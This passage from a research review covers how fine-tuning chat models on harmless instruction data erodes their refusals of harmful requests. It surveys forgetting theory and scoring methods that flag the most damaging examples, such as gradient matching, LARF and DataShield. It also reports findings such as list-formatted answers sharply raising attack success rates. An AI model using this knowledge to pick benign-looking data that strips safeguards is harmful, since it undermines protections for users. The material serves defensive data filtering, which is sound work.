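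Goldfarb and colleagues saw the same pattern in small neural networks trained to recognise digits, then retrained with a central square of each image scrambled. With 400 units per layer, forgetting was worst when the square was 16 to 24 pixels wide, covering between a third and three quarters of the image. With 20 units per layer, fully scrambled images caused about as much forgetting as partly scrambled ones. Chat models have far more weights than a typical fine-tuning dataset has examples, which would put them closer to the 400-unit networks, although the number of weights in a nonlinear network is only a rough guide to its spare capacity.

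Lin, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Theory on Forgetting and Generalization of Continual Learning*, measured similarity differently, as the distance between the ideal weights for the two tasks, $w_1^*$ and $w_2^*$. For $n$ examples per task, $p$ weights and noiseless data, the expected forgetting is

$$(r^2 - r)\lVert w_1^*\rVert^2 + \frac{n}{p}\lVert w_2^* - w_1^*\rVert^2, \qquad r = 1 - \frac{n}{p}.$$

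If there are half as many examples as weights and both ideal weight vectors have length 1, forgetting is −0.25 for identical tasks, which means that training on the second task improves performance on the first. Forgetting is 0.75 for unrelated tasks and 1.75 for directly opposed tasks. It rises steadily with the distance between the tasks, with no peak at intermediate distances.

Lin and colleagues reconcile this with the earlier experiments by examining the tasks classed there as intermediate. Tasks that share features but need opposed weights look half-similar, yet they cause more forgetting than tasks with nothing in common. They therefore produce a peak in forgetting somewhere in the middle of a scale from "identical" to "unrelated".

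In longer task sequences, less similar tasks can cause less forgetting. Lin and colleagues considered four tasks in which the first two share features with each other but not with the last two. Making the first two less alike reduced average forgetting, and the same happened in a network trained on handwritten digits. In their general formula, the distance between the first two tasks has the coefficient $(1-r)(r^3 + r^2 - r)$, where $r$ is one minus the ratio of examples to weights. This coefficient is negative only when $r$ is below about 0.62, so the effect needs more than 38 examples for every 100 weights.

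The negative part of the coefficient comes from how well the model performs on the second task immediately after learning it. A dissimilar first task lowers that initial performance, so there is less to lose later. The final model is no better, since the average error over all four tasks still rises as the tasks become less alike. In the usual safety experiment, a finished chat model is fine-tuned once, so the two-task result is the relevant one.

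The newest theoretical work agrees with earlier work about pairs of tasks but not about sequences. *Formalizing Forgetting* (2026) reports that a network forgot more of its first task when the last task in the sequence shared fewer classes with the first. It also reports less forgetting when similar tasks came close together, whereas Lin and colleagues recommend putting dissimilar tasks next to each other early in the sequence.

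Similarity may also explain very little about forgetting. Graham (2023), in *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simple program to find short routes through one network of points and then through an altered network. Over a hundred trials, forgetting varied widely, and similarity had no statistically significant effect of its own. The trials were unevenly spread over the range of similarity, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The program also stored its knowledge in a table with a separate entry for each situation, so the tasks could not share learned features.

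### Forecasting what a language model will forget

Researchers can't simply set how similar two language tasks are, so they have tried to predict which examples a model will forget. In *What Will My Model Forget?*, Jin and Ren (2024) fine-tuned models for 30 steps on one question that they had answered wrongly, then checked which of 3,600 examples from earlier training the models no longer answered correctly. Usually 1% to 10% were forgotten, and it was hard to tell from the text why. For instance, correcting a multiple-choice question about research methods in public relations made one model misjudge whether two questions about losing weight meant the same thing.

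The best forecaster uses a second language model, trained to turn each example into a vector, and predicts forgetting from the inner product of the vectors for the new example and the old one. It also uses how often earlier updates made the model being fine-tuned forget the old example. The baseline uses only that frequency, not what the model is learning. The table compares the forecasters by F1, a score out of 100 that is high only if a forecaster finds most of the forgotten examples and raises few false alarms.

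| Model | Training | Frequency only | Trained vectors and frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART0, 0.4 billion weights | Full | 55.8 | 67.2 |
| FLAN-T5, 0.8 billion | Full | 48.4 | 51.5 |
| FLAN-T5, 0.8 billion | LoRA | 43.9 | 48.7 |
| FLAN-T5, 3 billion | LoRA | 41.4 | 43.0 |

For models other than BART0, knowing what the model was about to learn added only 2 to 5 points. On task types the forecaster had not seen, its F1 for BART0 was 50.1, against 46.2 for frequency alone, and it fell to 34.9 without the frequency information. The forecasts were still useful for reducing forgetting. After a long series of corrections, BART0 had lost 9.3% of its earlier correct answers. Replaying random old examples during training cut the loss to 5.8%, and replaying the examples forecast to be forgotten cut it to 1.6%.

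Jin and Ren (2024), in *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, studied whole tasks rather than single corrections. They fine-tuned OLMo models, whose pre-training data are public, separately on 85 tasks and measured how much each run raised the loss on about 140,000 pre-training documents. Multiplying one number for each task (how much forgetting it causes) by one number for each document (how easily it is forgotten) captured more than half of the variation in these increases, without accounting for how the task and document matched. A sum of three such products captured at least 69% for the OLMo models and more than 88% for two older model families, but only about 65% for the newer OLMo2.

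Similarity, by contrast, predicted almost nothing. The table gives its correlation with forgetting in the one-billion-weight OLMo model.

| Measure of similarity between task and document | Correlation with forgetting |
|---|---|
| Shared words | −0.05 |
| Similarity of text representations | 0.02 |
| Inner product of their gradients | 0.06 |
| Inner product of the document's gradient and the actual change in weights | −0.003 |

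The last figure is the most surprising, because the first-order formula predicts the change in loss from just the gradient at the start of training and the weight change. Even with the true weight change, that gradient did not help predict which documents the model would forget. This would be expected if the gradients change substantially over a full fine-tuning run.

Jin and Ren did better by measuring forgetting on 30 examples after a new fine-tuning run and filling in the rest of the table from earlier runs with a similar pattern. For OLMo-7B-Instruct this reached an F1 of 58.2, compared with 6.4 for random guessing. But adding an average effect for the task to an average effect for the example reached 55.8, so modeling how particular tasks affect particular examples again added little. The method also can't predict anything until the model has been at least partly fine-tuned on the new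 task.

Gradients predicted forgetting much better in an experiment from *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (Yang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave five Qwen and Llama models a set of benchmark questions, trained each model on the ones it got wrong, and checked which of its correct answers it then lost. Among the correct answers whose gradients conflicted with the training gradient, they compared the third that conflicted most with the third that conflicted least. The strong-conflict group lost more in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark. On a general-knowledge test, a Qwen model with 3 billion weights lost 38% of the strong-conflict group and 0% of the weak-conflict group. The gap was small only for a Llama model on medical questions, which lost 12.6% and 11.1%.

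The two results conflict less than they appear to. Yang and colleagues compared the extremes among questions of the same format from the same benchmark, while Jin and Ren correlated every task with every document. Yang and colleagues also used raw inner products, which give more weight to long gradients, and gradients tend to be longer on questions the model answers with little confidence. The strong-conflict group may therefore contain many answers that almost any further training would have flipped.

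A second experiment gives better evidence that conflict itself causes forgetting. Yang and colleagues froze every weight whose contribution to the inner product was negative, usually half to three quarters of all weights. The models then kept all their correct answers and learned about as many new ones as before, or more.

### A hypothesis about refusals

None of these experiments measured refusals, so anything they imply about safety is a hypothesis. In the linear models, forgetting was a danger when tasks shared a feature but required different outputs. Harmless instructions and harmful requests have a lot in common, since both may ask for a list of steps or open with "How do I", but a safety-trained model should answer the harmless ones and refuse the harmful ones. Training it to answer harmless instructions directly could therefore change how it responds to these shared features, making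 it more likely to answer harmful requests too.

To represent this, the two-weight model has to start out answering harmless requests, as a chat model does before fine-tuning. The model refuses when its refusal score $s = w \cdot x$ is positive. The first feature is present in every request and the second only in harmful ones, so a harmless request is (1, 0) and a harmful one is (1, 1). With weights (−1, 2), the scores are −1 and +1, so the model answers the harmless request and refuses the harmful one.

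Suppose the model is now fine-tuned on harmless requests with direct answers. The loss for answering is $\log(1 + e^{s})$, which falls from 0.31 at $s = -1$ to 0.08 at $s = -2.5$. Training therefore keeps lowering the first weight even though the model already behaved correctly. When that weight reaches −2.5, the harmful request scores −0.5 and the model answers it. The second weight is still 2, so the model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones as sharply as before. This fits what Cao and colleagues saw in chat models, where harmful requests stayed distinguishable but shifted towards the harmless side just before the answer.

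If the hypothesis is right, the damage should grow with the overlap in features rather than peak at intermediate similarity, because the required outputs are opposed. Harmless examples with direct answers should do the most damage when their internal representations closely resemble those of harmful requests. Examples the model would already have answered the same way should do less damage, since they leave less loss for training to reduce. That agrees with Fraser and colleagues' result for answers the model had written itself.

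The size of the effect is a problem, though. A model that refuses only one harmless request in a thousand has a loss of about 0.001 on the choice between refusing and answering, so that choice produces very little gradient. Most of the loss on a dataset like Alpaca must come from the wording of the answers. The hypothesis would probably work in such a model only if changing how replies open weakened refusals as a side effect. This is possible if refusal depends mainly on the first few tokens, as Guan and colleagues argue.

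The hypothesis could also become too flexible to test. It seems to explain why Alpaca weakened refusals while school arithmetic mostly didn't, since arithmetic problems look less like harmful requests. But arithmetic problems are also requests with direct answers, and they weakened refusals in OLMo-2-13B. This model might represent arithmetic and harmful requests more similarly than other models do, and Ramasesh and colleagues did find that feature overlap depends on a network's earlier training. However, this explanation would be a prediction only if someone measured the overlap in each model before fine-tuning it.

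## Which harmless examples have gradients like those of harmful ones?

If harmless examples erode safety because a model handles them much as it handles harmful ones, researchers should be able to find the risky examples before fine-tuning. *What's in Your "Safe" Data?*, published by Luxi He and colleagues in April 2024, was the first attempt to do this. The researchers scored the examples in the Alpaca and Dolly datasets by their similarity to a few harmful answers, fine-tuned a chat model on the 100 highest-scoring examples, and counted how often it then complied with harmful requests.

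### Comparing activations and comparing gradients

For their anchor set, He and colleagues took ten requests about illegal activities, each with an answer that complied, from the 100 openly harmful examples that Qi, Zeng and colleagues had used in 2023. They then paired the same ten requests with safe answers, some of which were stock refusals while others explained why the model would not help.

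Their first method, representation matching, compares activations. The model reads a training example $z$, both request and answer, and the method records $h(z)$, the final activations at the answer's last token. This vector can reflect the whole example because each token's activations depend on all the tokens before it. For each harmful anchor, the method picks the training examples whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity to the anchor's. It doesn't use the safe answers. He and colleagues reasoned that examples with similar activations would probably push the weights in similar directions, but the method doesn't check this.

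Gradient matching compares each example's gradient with those of the harmful answers. He et al. normalised the gradients, as Xia et al. had done, and computed them on only the first ten tokens of each answer, which they found more informative.

There is good evidence that the opening of an answer largely determines whether it is a refusal. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that Llama-2-7b-Chat began 96.1% of its responses to the HEx-PHI prompts with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the prompts, but to only 2.1% when they made its answers start with "I apologize, but I cannot". Averaging the gradient over all tokens in a 300-token answer would give the first ten about 3% of the weight, so the part that concerns refusal could easily be obscured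 by the rest.

He and colleagues compared ten tokens with five, but not with whole answers, so they tested only part of the argument for a cutoff. The top-ranked examples produced an ASR of 54.8% with ten tokens and 44.8% with five, while the bottom-ranked examples stayed near 6% either way. A cutoff may not be essential, since Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, computed gradients over whole examples and their filter still lowered ASR.

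### Subtracting similarity to safe answers

The final version of gradient matching uses both sets of anchors. It averages the gradients of the harmful answers into one vector, $g_{\text{harm}}$, and those of the safe answers into another, $g_{\text{safe}}$. An example with gradient $g(z)$ gets the score

$$s(z) = \langle g(z), g_{\text{harm}}\rangle - \langle g(z), g_{\text{safe}}\rangle = \langle g(z),\; g_{\text{harm}} - g_{\text{safe}}\rangle.$$

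He and colleagues call this bidirectional anchoring. Averaging saves computation, because each training example needs comparing with two vectors instead of twenty.

The right-hand form shows why the subtraction can help. Both anchor sets contain the same requests, and their answers are English sentences on the same subjects, so their gradients probably have much in common. The subtraction cancels what they share and leaves the direction that separates complying with these requests from declining them.

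Suppose each gradient has two entries, the first for what the anchor sets share and the second for what separates them. Let $g_{\text{harm}}$ be (0.8, 0.6) and $g_{\text{safe}}$ be (0.8, −0.6). The table lists scores for four training examples, each with a gradient of length one.

| Example | Gradient | Agreement with harmful answers | Agreement with safe answers | Two-sided score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
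| P | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| Q | (−0.8, 0.6) | −0.28 | −1.00 | 0.72 |
| R | (1, 0) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| S | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.28 | 1.00 | −0.72 |

Q resembles example E in the earlier two-weight model. A one-sided score ranks Q as the safest of the four, safer even than S, whose gradient is identical to that of the safe answers. It also ranks R as the second most dangerous, although R doesn't change the balance between complying and refusing. Two-sided scoring ranks P and Q as the most dangerous and S as the safest.

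### The effect of 100 examples

He et al. fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-2-7b-Chat on 100 examples at a time, for five passes in batches of 20 (25 training steps). They repeated each experiment with five random seeds. They tested the model on the 520 harmful instructions in AdvBench, and GPT-3.5 graded the answers from 1 to 5. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of answers that scored 5, and it was 0% before fine-tuning. The table gives the average ASR, with the standard deviation across runs in brackets.

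| Training data | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 13.0% (8.6) | 8.2% (5.0) |
| Top 100 by representation matching | 71.0% (2.0) | 31.8% (6.0) |
| Top 100 by two-sided gradient matching | 66.5% (5.5) | 53.3% (17.4) |
| Whole dataset | 34.6% (9.2) | 44.8% (8.2) |

Examples selected by either method did clearly more damage than a random sample of the same size. On Alpaca, the selected examples did about as much damage as 100 openly harmful ones, which gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 65.8%. Under a keyword judge, the ASR after training on the selected examples was about 95%, so the model had almost stopped refusing. The GPT-3.5 figures are lower partly because GPT-3.5 was instructed to mark down vague or repetitive answers.

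Fine-tuning on a hundred examples selected from the dataset damaged safety more than fine-tuning on all tens of thousands, which suggests that the rest of the dataset dilutes their effect. However, the model saw the whole dataset only once, in batches of 128, so the difference could also come from the training recipe.

Examples chosen with Llama-2-7b-Chat also damaged other models. The next table gives the ASR after training each model on the same Alpaca selections.

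| Model fine-tuned | Random | Representation matching | Gradient matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 13.0% | 71.0% | 66.5% |
| Llama-2-13b-Chat | 28.8% | 71.8% | 61.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Chat | 25.9% | 57.0% | 43.3% |
| Gemma-7B-Instruct | 34.2% | 49.3% | 48.8% |

For gradient matching, the gap between selected and random examples falls from 53 points in the model that produced the scores to 15 in Gemma, Google's open model. Scores from one model can therefore help rank data for another, but they are a poor guide to how much damage to expect. Some transfers increased the damage. The Dolly examples chosen by representation matching produced an ASR of 31.8% in the 7-billion-parameter model used to select them and 63.1% in the 13-billion-parameter version. This suggests that the methods partly detect something in the text itself, such as its format, that affects many models.

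### When the least similar examples do the damage

Gradient matching worked only with the safe anchors. The following table compares results with and without them on Llama-2-7b-Chat. The random examples are the same in both versions because they weren't selected by score.

| Dataset | Anchors | Top 100 | Random 100 | Bottom 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | Harmful only | 46.6% | 13.0% | 53.1% |
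| Alpaca | Harmful and safe | 66.5% | 13.0% | 3.8% |
| Dolly | Harmful only | 4.9% | 8.2% | 47.9% |
| Dolly | Harmful and safe | 53.3% | 8.2% | 17.5% |

Ranking examples using harmful anchors alone failed even more clearly on Dolly than on Alpaca, because the order was reversed. The examples most similar to harmful answers were slightly safer than random ones, and the least similar did almost ten times as much damage.

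These two-sided results fit the idea that the damage to safety depends on whether training favours complying over refusing. They are strong evidence against the simple idea that harmless data erode safety because they resemble harmful data. If resemblance were the cause, the least similar examples should have been the safest, and they were not.

He and colleagues found that the gradients of randomly selected examples had an average cosine similarity of −0.04 with those of harmful answers. By the first-order formula, a training step on such data should make harmful answers slightly less likely, yet training on 100 random Alpaca examples raised the attack success rate from 0% to 13.0%. Training may have reduced the likelihood of refusals even more than that of harmful answers, or the gradients may have changed over the 25 steps.

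The problem also affects rankings based on activations. In *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) ranked Alpaca examples by their activations in a middle layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and compared one-sided with two-sided scoring on groups of 1,000. With harmful anchors only, the top-ranked group did less damage than with two-sided scoring, and the bottom-ranked group did significantly more.

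He and colleagues did not test ranking examples by dissimilarity to safe answers alone, so it remains unclear how much the harmful anchors contribute. If that ranking worked equally well, similarity to harmful examples would be unnecessary. Another test of a risk score is whether low-scoring data erodes safety less than random data. Two-sided scoring passes this test on Alpaca, but the lowest-scoring Dolly examples gave an ASR of 17.5%, compared with 8.2% for random ones. The standard deviations are 12.0 and 5.0 points, so the two rates could easily be equal, but there is no sign that the score finds unusually safe data in Dolly. Guo and colleagues later found that even the 100 examples with the least gradient conflict left the ASR above 52%.

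The results also depend on the number and category of anchors. In one comparison, the top-ranked examples gave an ASR of 54.8% with ten harmful anchors and 17.1% with five. With ten anchors about hate speech instead of illegal activities, the top 100 gave 40.2% and the bottom 100 gave 11.1%. He et al. suggest that drawing anchors from a single category makes their average less noisy, but these results show that some categories work better than others. Guan et al. criticise this dependence on outside examples, and they found similarly damaging data in Alpaca and Dolly using their own anchor-free score.

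### Lists and mathematics

Representation matching picked only lists and bullet points from Alpaca, such as five ways to motivate yourself or four tips for saving money. Gradient matching picked a wider range. With the illegal-activity anchors, 45 of its top 100 Alpaca examples were requests for a list, and many others were requests for a multi-step process. With the hate-speech anchors, 32 of the top 100 were mathematics or unit conversions, including a request for the sum of 2 and 6. In Dolly, about half of the top-ranked answers began as lists.

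He and colleagues tested whether these formats were dangerous in themselves by using keywords in the requests to find examples of each type, then drawing from them at random. A hundred random Alpaca lists gave an ASR of 39.4%, and a hundred random mathematics examples gave 56.3%, compared with 13.0% for a sample of all types. Format or subject therefore accounts for much of what the scores detect. The top-ranked examples still did more damage than either group, although the gap for mathematics is small compared with the variation between runs. He and colleagues also note that the mathematics result depended on which questions they drew.

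A rewriting experiment by He and colleagues gives stronger evidence about lists because it kept the requests and most of the wording fixed. They reformatted the answers in 100 random Alpaca examples as lists, sometimes just by putting "1." in front of an ordinary essay, and the attack success rate rose from 13.0% to 55.5%. Almost all the sample answers they print from models trained on the flagged data are also numbered lists, so the models seem to have carried the format over from harmless requests to harmful ones.

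He and colleagues also tested GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. Fine-tuning on 100 random problems gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 41.0%. Two-sided gradient matching ranked the problems correctly, with an ASR of 53.4% for the top 100 and 19.4% for the bottom 100. Representation matching, which had done best on Alpaca, ranked them in the wrong order, with 18.3% for the top 100 and 47.3% for the bottom 100. The researchers conclude that gradient matching is more reliable across datasets, which makes sense because activations don't directly measure how training will change the weights.

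The GSM8K experiment is also weak evidence that a developer could remove risky examples without losing much performance. The model solved 18.4% of 500 test problems before fine-tuning, 21.0% after training on either the top or random examples, and 19.2% after training on the bottom ones. But these gains are too small to show whether the safer examples teach arithmetic as well as the others.

How much GSM8K erodes safety depends on how the model is trained. Qi, Panda and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on the whole dataset for three passes, and its ASR rose only from 1.5% to 3.3%. They used a lower learning rate, batches of 64 and a different set of harmful prompts. Batch size may explain part of the gap, because He and colleagues found that their top-ranked GSM8K examples did far less damage in batches of 50 than in batches of 10 or 20. A single example has more influence on each training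 step when batches are smaller, and He and colleagues score each example separately.

The gradient measurements don't explain why mathematics did as much damage as lists. The gradients of lists had an average cosine similarity of 0.05 with those of the harmful answers, and GSM8K's only 0.01, yet fine-tuning on random samples of the two gave attack success rates of 39.4% and 41.0%. The sign of the cosine separates both from random data, but its size is a poor predictor of the damage.

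Results from a much larger dataset weaken the case that mathematics as a category is risky. Reddy and colleagues scored the 939,343 examples of Tulu 3, a widely used training set, and removed the 20% whose gradients agreed most with those of unsafe answers. If mathematics were especially risky, they should have removed more than 20% of it. They removed 19.4% of one collection based on GSM8K, 17.2% of another mathematics collection and 7.9% of a third. In the second collection, the filter removed arithmetic story problems more often than problems with explicit algebra. However, their score used no safe anchors, and they describe the patterns as suggestive.

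### Format, directness or answer length?

Training on lists could be dangerous because many harmful requests also call for them. AdvBench prompts often ask for step-by-step instructions, a tutorial or an outline. A model that has learned to answer such requests with "1." may do so even when the request is harmful. Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Style Breaks Safety*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on several versions of 1,000 Alpaca instructions, including one that asked for lists and one that asked for poems, and then gave it 2,134 harmful prompts rewritten in the same styles. The attack success rate rose most sharply when the style of the test prompts matched that of the training data.

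Part of the damage that He and colleagues attribute to lists may therefore come from their choice of test prompts. Not all of it can, because Xiao and colleagues found that training on lists raised the ASR more overall than training on any other style, including on prompts that didn't request a list. Training on varied styles raised it least.

Flagged answers may also be unusually direct. Chat models often open harmless answers with a phrase such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", whereas many datasets go straight to the answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues point out that a model confident in its usual opening has a high loss on the first tokens of such data, so fine-tuning makes large updates there. They suggest that these updates also disrupt the openings of refusals. When they trained Llama-2-7b-Chat on Samsum, a set of summarised conversations, the attack success rate reached 22.1% after ten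 steps and only 25.5% after more than 600.

In their experiments, raising the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps cut the final ASR on Samsum from 23.4% to 3.8%, and the summaries were just as good. Large early steps therefore seem to cause most of the damage in that case. Fraser and colleagues found that training a model on its own answers does little harm, which also fits the directness explanation because those answers keep the model's usual openings. One pass over self-written answers to Dolly questions even made the model safer.

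Directness can't explain the rewriting experiment, though. The essay that He and colleagues turned into a list already began with its first point, as do many other Alpaca answers, yet random Alpaca examples produced an ASR of only 13.0%. Adding "1." gives the answers a shared opening. Ordinary answers begin in many different ways, so they shift the model's first-token probabilities in different directions, while a hundred lists all raise the probability of the same token. This would also explain why varied styles did the least damage in Xiao and colleagues' experiment, but neither team tested it directly.

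Answer length is the weakest of the three explanations. Very short answers can weaken refusals, and some of the flagged mathematics answers are single numbers. But the most damaging group in the main experiment, the Alpaca examples chosen by representation matching, were lists, often several full sentences long. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* reports that unnormalised scores favour short answers, which don't always do more damage. In Tulu 3, the examples that Reddy and colleagues removed were clearly shorter than the rest in only six of the 11 main subsets.

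The published experiments don't separate these explanations for mathematics, because He and colleagues rewrote only answers of mixed types as lists. Adding the model's usual opening to GSM8K answers without changing the calculations would show whether the arithmetic matters or only the way the answers begin.

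## Which scores rank examples best by the damage they do?

Two-sided gradient matching picks out damaging examples in Alpaca and Dolly, but it depends on a few anchor answers, and the Dolly examples it scores lowest were no safer than random ones. Researchers have since tried scoring examples by their gradient size, the activations they produce in one layer, the model's initial tendency to refuse the request, and the direction in which they move the weights. Most of these tests cover only the top and bottom of a ranking. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* compares several methods on groups taken from the whole range, where most of the methods do much worse.

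### Gradient size

Guan and colleagues wanted a score that needs no anchor set. They expected unusual examples to push a model's weights furthest from where safety training left them, and looked for such examples with self-influence, the squared length of an example's gradient $g(z)$. With their correction for answer length, an example whose answer has $n$ tokens scores

$$s(z) = \log(\lVert g(z)\rVert^2 + 1) + \log(n + 1).$$

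Ignoring the added 1s, which hardly matter for large numbers, this score is the logarithm of $n\lVert g(z)\rVert^2$. Wen and colleagues found that the gradient norm usually falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The second term cancels this effect of answer length, so the score is high only when the gradient is large for an answer of that length.

Guan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on 100 examples at a time and had GPT-4 grade the fine-tuned model's answers to harmful prompts from 1 (harmless) to 5. With examples from Alpaca, the average grade was 1.13 for random examples, 3.47 for those with the highest self-influence, and 3.52 for those chosen by gradient matching. With Dolly, the grades were 1.21, 3.71 and 3.40. Self-influence and gradient matching are about equally good at finding very damaging examples.

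Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, score each example by the length of its gradient alone, without correcting for the length of the answer. They ranked the examples in Dolly by this score and fine-tuned two models on 3,000 examples at a time. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on AdvBench.

| Model | Before | Largest gradients | Random | Closest to the median |
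|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2.1% | 18.4% | 12.7% | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 3.2% | 15.1% | 9.8% | 4.9% |

Examples may produce large gradients where safety training changed the model most, so training on them would undo the change. Consistent with this, the models trained on the examples with the largest gradients made predictions closer to those of the original pre-trained model than the other models did.

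Bach and colleagues also built a filter for training on four datasets in a row. In each batch, it discards examples with extreme losses and keeps the 20% of the batch whose gradient lengths are closest to the median. Averaged over the stages of training, Qwen2.5's ASR was 36.7% with all the data, 31.1% with a random 20% and 10.2% with the filter. Keeping the examples with the smallest gradients instead lowered ASR to 8.4% but reduced task performance by 0.8 points. The filter measures gradients at each training step using the current weights. The experiment with 3,000 Dolly examples used gradients from the original model, so it is the better test of whether gradients can predict damage before training.

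On its own, capping the length of the gradient reduced the attack success rate only to 31.2%. Bach and colleagues take this as evidence that the examples themselves cause the damage, rather than the size of the steps. This argument is weak because they trained with a version of Adam, whose steps change very little when all the gradients shrink.

Ranking examples by raw gradient norm also largely ranks them by answer length. The high-gradient answers averaged 11.5 tokens, the middle ones 55 and the low-gradient ones 202. Bach and colleagues used Llama Guard as their judge, and Vishnubhotla and colleagues had seen it label meaningless one-letter answers unsafe. Some of the apparent damage from training on short answers may therefore be measurement error.

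### Activations in a single layer

Li and colleagues compare activations, as He and colleagues did in representation matching, but they choose the layer by experiment. Their method, LARF, strengthens one layer by multiplying its weights by 1.1 or 1.2, weakens it by multiplying them by 0.9 or 0.8, and counts refusals each time. It uses harmless requests that the model tends to refuse by mistake, since small changes to the weights easily tip these decisions. If $c_l^+$ and $c_l^-$ are the numbers of refusals with layer $l$ strengthened and weakened by a fraction $\alpha$, the layer's sensitivity is

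$$k_l = \max_{\alpha \in \{0.1,\,0.2\}} \frac{c_l^+(\alpha) - c_l^-(\alpha)}{\alpha}.$$

The most sensitive layer was the 13th in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the 18th in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. LARF records the activations $r(z)$ at that layer for the last token of each training example and scores the example by

$$s(z) = \cos(r(z), r_{\text{harm}}) - \cos(r(z), r_{\text{safe}}),$$

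where $r_{\text{harm}}$ and $r_{\text{safe}}$ are average activations for harmful requests followed by harmful answers and by refusals. To check the choice of layer, Li and colleagues repeated the ranking of Alpaca with each layer of Llama-3 from the 11th to the 31st. The top 1,000 examples from the 13th did the most damage on all three of their benchmarks.

In the LARF paper's comparison, HarmBench attacks on Llama-3.1 succeeded 3.5% of the time before fine-tuning and 18.5% after training on 1,000 random Alpaca examples. Training on the 1,000 examples LARF ranked most harmful raised the rate to 39.0%, while the top 1,000 from gradient matching gave only 12.5%, less than the random sample. Training on LARF's bottom 1,000 lowered it to 0%. LARF also needs less compute because it doesn't calculate gradients. It ranked Alpaca in half an hour on one GPU, while gradient matching took three hours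 on four.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, also use one layer, but they measure how far an example would pull the model from its present answer. They took 100 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal, and averaged the activations over the tokens of each answer. The average for the harmful answers minus the average for the refusals is the compliance direction, $v$. They use the layer in which the two groups of answers separate most cleanly along $v$, measured as

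$$\frac{v^\top S_{\text{between}}\, v}{v^\top (S_{\text{between}} + S_{\text{within}})\, v}.$$

$S_{\text{between}}$ describes the spread between the two groups and $S_{\text{within}}$ the spread inside each of them, so a value near 1 means that the groups hardly overlap. An example with request $x$ and target answer $y'$ then gets the score

$$s(x, y') = (h(y') - h(y)) \cdot v,$$

where $y$ is the model's own answer to $x$ and $h$ is the average activation over an answer. An answer that the model wrote itself scores zero, which agrees with Fraser and colleagues' finding that such answers do little harm.

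Generating a fresh answer to every request takes a lot of computation, so in practice DataShield replaces $h(y)$ with the activation at the last token of the request. With this shortcut, an answer the model wrote itself can get a nonzero score. To support the shortcut, Zhang and colleagues report a correlation above 0.9 between the average shift and GPT-4's compliance ratings, calculated over accepting and refusing answers from seven datasets. The correlation shows that $v$ separates acceptance from refusal, but it doesn't show that the shortcut ranks harmless examples the same way as the full formula.

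Zhang and colleagues compared DataShield with other methods, including one that ranks examples by how likely Llama Guard considers them to be unsafe. The table gives the ASR of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on DirectHarm4, a set of harmful prompts that fine-tuned models are especially prone to answer. The ASR was 12.8% before fine-tuning.

| Ranking method | Alpaca, top 1,000 | Alpaca, bottom 1,000 | Dolly, top 1,000 | Dolly, bottom 1,000 |
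|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 43.8% | 18.8% | 82.5% | 66.8% |
| Gradient matching | 51.3% | 30.0% | 79.3% | 55.5% |
| LARF | 50.5% | 1.3% | 81.5% | 9.5% |
| DataShield | 63.8% | 1.5% | 91.0% | 2.0% |
| Random 1,000 | 36.8% | 36.8% | 37.0% | 37.0% |

On Dolly, the methods differ much more at the bottom of the ranking than at the top. All four found extremely damaging examples, but the examples that gradient matching and Llama Guard ranked as safest did more damage than random ones. Only the two methods based on a single layer found data that left the model safer than before. Across three models, two datasets and three benchmarks, DataShield's top group did the most damage in 16 of 18 comparisons.

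The single-layer methods flag different kinds of data as dangerous than Bach and colleagues do. Of the 1,000 Alpaca examples that LARF ranked highest for Llama-3.1, 872 had answers set out point by point, compared with 276 in an average thousand. Answers in the top 1,000 averaged 349 tokens, compared with 138. The Dolly examples that DataShield ranked riskiest were also long, and many were brainstorming tasks or open questions. Those it ranked safest were mostly classification, information extraction and questions about a supplied passage. Yet classification and questions about a passage make up 44% of Bach and colleagues' high-gradient group, which did more damage than random data. The other 56% could be responsible for the extra damage, but nobody has trained on the two parts separately.

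### An initial tendency to refuse

If fine-tuning erodes safety by replacing refusals with answers, the riskiest harmless requests should be those that the model is already inclined to refuse. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, measure this inclination as the original model's loss on a fixed refusal sentence $r$, averaged over its tokens:

$$\ell_{\text{refuse}}(x) = -\frac{1}{|r|}\log p(r \mid x; \theta_0).$$

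A low refusal loss means that a refusal is likely. Across four sets of 100 harmless examples with identical answers, the harm grade on AdvBench (on a scale from 1 to 5) rose from 1.07 to 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03 as the average refusal loss fell from 1.19 to 0.89, 0.58 and 0.26.

The order matches the prediction, but it comes from four data points on one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with one random seed. Ordinary datasets may also contain too few requests that the model refuses for the measure to be very useful. Before fine-tuning, the same model refused only 2% of the 100 Alpaca examples that Wang and colleagues took from He and colleagues as a comparison. Refusal loss is therefore unlikely to explain most of the damage from Alpaca's list and arithmetic examples, although it could add information to another score.

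### Drift towards a harmful model

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* proposes a score called SQSD (sample-level quantification of safety degradation). SQSD compares a training example with the total change in weights over a full training run, whereas gradient matching compares it with the first weight update that a few harmful answers would cause.

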